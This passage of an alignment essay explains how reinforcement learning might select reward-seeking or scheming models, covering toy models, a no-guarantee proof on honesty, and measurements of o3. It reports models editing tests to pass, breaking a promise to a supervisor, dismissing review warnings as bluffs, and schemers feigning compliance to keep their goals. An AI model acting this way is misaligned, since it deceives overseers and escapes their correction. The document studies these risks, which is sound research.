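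A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to be the system used in deployment, and would give up reward for that if necessary. As long as high reward gets a model deployed, it behaves like the other two. A fourth possibility is a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but believes that users want whatever earns reward. It would keep matching the intended goal during training without intending to deceive anyone.

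Developers can make the intended goal more competitive with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting flaws in the scoring is acceptable. A model whose goal is to follow instructions can then exploit those flaws too and earn the same reward as a reward-seeker. This removes episodes that would have favoured the wrong goal but adds none that favour the intended one, so which goal the model learns may still depend on inductive bias.

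### How diversity could favour reward-seeking

More environments usually make narrow proxies less useful, but they may also increase the advantage of a strategy that works everywhere. *Physics of RL* explores this with the toy model mentioned earlier, in which only some attempts involve reasoning about how to earn reward. In each environment, these make up a fraction p of all attempts and have an average reward of s, the *reward-seeking skill*. The rest have an average reward of l, the *local skill*. The expected reward is then

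ps + (1 − p)l

If p is 1%, s is 0.9 and l is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.504. Reward-seeking earns 0.4 more per attempt on average, so training makes it more common. But 99% of the attempts are practice for the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

The outcome depends on the learning speeds of the two skills and of the tendency to seek reward, which the post sets separately. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it, and both can eventually reach the maximum reward. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a large advantage that the local skill is slow to close, or by starting with no advantage but improving so quickly that it pulls ahead.

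When a system trains in several environments, what it learns in one can transfer to the others. A system that learns to think about the grader more often when it writes code may also do so when it plays a game, while a trick for sorting lists may be useless elsewhere. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which training selects reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows why such a threshold can exist. In the earlier two-policy model, overcoming odds of 100 to 1 under the plain policy-gradient rule took about 10,900 episodes at a full advantage of 1. Suppose reward-seeking faces the same odds, but its advantage halves every 200 episodes as the local skill improves. Training of any length then has no more effect than about 290 episodes at full advantage, so reward-seeking stays rare.

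Now suppose there are N such environments. Local skills do not transfer between them, but each environment passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other environment. The push in each one is therefore multiplied by

1 + 0.1(N − 1)

Reward-seeking needs about 38 times the original push, so the critical diversity is about 370 environments. If reward-seeking started at odds of 1 to 1,000, the critical diversity would be about 3,500 environments. When local skills transfer better, the advantage disappears sooner and reward-seeking needs more environments.

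In the post's own model, critical diversity similarly rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, following a roughly straight line on log-log axes. A very rare tendency can therefore still win if the environments are diverse enough. The pattern also appeared in simulations of up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. These simulations assumed that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post rescales the distances between environments to obtain convenient thresholds, so the absolute numbers mean little.

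If this hypothesis is right, new environments could discourage some proxies and encourage others. Suppose a developer has 400 environments, each with its own superficial shortcut. A system that relies on shortcuts has to learn 400 of them, and changing the environments may break many. A reward-seeker can use one approach in all 400, but the intended goal, such as doing what the user asks, also applies in all of them. Diverse environments may therefore favour general goals over narrow ones without favouring the intended goal over reward-seeking.

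Commenters on the post similarly argued that wide usefulness doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from better alternatives, because arithmetic and most of the abstract reasoning skills that developers want are also useful in many environments. Another commenter thought that drives specific to a context might make the best strategies easier to find there, in which case reward-seeking would lose its assumed advantage.

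The most substantial objection is that the model leaves out how much learning each approach requires. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill in each environment, a system might do better to improve that skill directly. But if one general approach can replace hundreds of separate skills, accounting for learning would favour reward-seeking even more. The model also assumes that improving the local skill does not help attempts that involve reward-seeking. The author regards this as unrealistic and notes that dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

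The post reports no experiments on real models. It proposes an experiment in which reward-seeking gives a language model a measurable advantage, supervised training sets how often the model reasons this way at the start, and RL is then run on different numbers of environments. If the hypothesis is correct, training on more environments should let reward-seeking take over even when it is rarer at the start.

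### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Their proof assumes nothing about how fast a system learns.

Their proof concerns agents that behave optimally in every condition that training covers. A training strategy is *indifferent* between these agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The central lemma supposes that training is ambiguous between two objectives, U and U′, so both have the same optimal policies throughout training, and that the two diverge substantially somewhere else. An indifferent strategy may then produce an agent that pursues U′ where they diverge. The proof has four steps:

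1. Consider an agent that behaves optimally for U′ in all conditions, including those outside training.
2. In training, every policy that is optimal for U′ is also optimal for U, so this agent earns the maximum reward.
3. The strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, so it may produce this one.
4. In some condition outside training, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly on U, and so does this agent.

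To apply the lemma to honesty, let U reward true answers and U′ reward answers an evaluator would judge true. The two objectives agree throughout training if the evaluator makes no mistakes there, but they diverge in any other condition where the evaluator would make mistakes. The strategy may therefore produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own beliefs.

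In an example adapted from the paper, a model answers questions about the weather using instrument readings from a station. Its developers see the same readings and judge every answer correctly during training. Later, the wind gauge jams at zero. The model learns about the fault, but the developers do not. An honest model estimates the wind from the other readings, while a model that predicts the developers' judgement answers that there is no wind.

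The proof does not depend on the length of training, so more compute cannot provide the missing guarantee. Better evaluation can help, because developers who learn to spot a jammed gauge can include such cases in training and reward the right answer. The two objectives then diverge only where the improved evaluator still makes mistakes. If it made none, predicting the evaluator would be harmless, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact that matters.

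The theorem is about certainty and does not give a probability. It would still hold if a training method produced an honest agent in 999,999 runs out of a million, as long as the developers could not rule out the exception. The learner's inductive bias might strongly favour honesty, or it might favour predicting the evaluator. The theorem also does not cover methods that use evidence about a model's internal computations, which could distinguish agents that behave identically.

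### Signs of reward-seeking in training

Changing what a model believes about its grader can sometimes reveal a goal that matched the intended one throughout training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking this way. They train a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model has no such behavior to imitate.

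Teaching the model about the grader alone would not be enough. If it learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore train two copies. One learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

share of A when the grader prefers A − share of A when users prefer A

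A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in short programming tasks and mostly did so in three other tests, although the model trained to please users sometimes still leaned slightly towards the grader.

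OpenAI's o3 model was tested at four stages of the RL that taught it skills, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly later in training, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. At the late stage, it broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. At the early stage, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late model's honesty therefore depended far more than the early model's on what it thought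 would earn reward.

This is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. Later stages had received more training, and longer training on a less varied set of environments might have had the same effect, so the comparison does not test the critical diversity hypothesis.

It also doesn't establish why reward-seeking increased. Faulty scoring is one possible cause, because it gives reward-seekers more reward than systems with the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks it could pass by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model trained the same way, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

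Obvious cheating is a less likely explanation for o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the part of the run they studied. Yet the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be scored or monitored, in tests of both skill and alignment. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The trend also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

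Thinking about the grader might help a model earn reward without cheating. For instance, it might help the model guess which of several reasonable answers to an ambiguous task will pass. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. This fits the toy model's assumption that reward-seeking has an advantage, but interfering with a network can also reduce performance for other reasons.

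None of these results shows whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction conflicts with a hint about what earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even after being warned that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff.

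One commenter thought that a schemer would have avoided such an obvious sign of misalignment. Another replied that the model often expected not to be caught, or decided that the developers wanted it to follow the hint. It had also not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect this behaviour to have bad consequences for it. He doubted that this model was pursuing a long-term plan, but argued that researchers currently cannot tell the two kinds of reward-seeking apart.

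### Why training might still remove schemers

A schemer has to keep some reasoning ready for when performing well no longer serves its goal. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning may never develop or may fade through disuse. Even then, the likely result is a fitness-seeker rather than a system with the intended goal. The argument is also weaker if the schemer regularly uses this reasoning to check for opportunities to act.

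Carlsmith discusses a related problem for schemers that perform well to protect their goals from change. Suppose one schemer wants to fill the world with gold and another with silver. Both perform well in training for the same reason, so reward does nothing to preserve either goal, and other influences on the weights could turn the first schemer into the second. A schemer that expects this has less reason to cooperate with training. But the goal may only drift from one dangerous aim to another. Some schemers also might not mind the drift, for example if they value their own survival more than any particular goal.

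Another reply is that real schemers make mistakes, which training can punish. Suppose a schemer misjudges the scoring in one episode out of 1,000 and loses a reward of 1 each time. The earlier two-policy model needed about 460 separating episodes to overcome odds of 100 to 1, so training would need about 460,000 episodes in total. However, training can also teach the schemer to make fewer mistakes. If its error rate halves every 100,000 episodes, the run will only ever contain about 144 separating episodes, and the odds will settle at about 24 to 1 in the schemer's favour.

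There is some evidence that models can learn about their graders in this way. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Safety training also had uneven effects on o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and visible reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the larger drop in this reasoning meant that the model had better motives or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

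The timing of adversarial training, which looks for situations where a model behaves badly, may therefore matter. Carlsmith suggests making it more intensive before the model understands that it is in training. At that stage, the match between the model's goal and the intended one is still accidental, so new environments can break it. This timing would be harder to arrange for a language model that has read about AI training before RL begins.

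A model's starting goal also matters, because RL tends to preserve it if it already earns full reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) emphasises the model's state just before heavy RL, after it has learned from text and example answers. Developers can influence this starting point by choosing the training text and examples, even when they cannot design an episode that separates the two motives. But if faulty scoring gives reward-seekers higher reward, a good starting point may only delay the change to reward-seeking.
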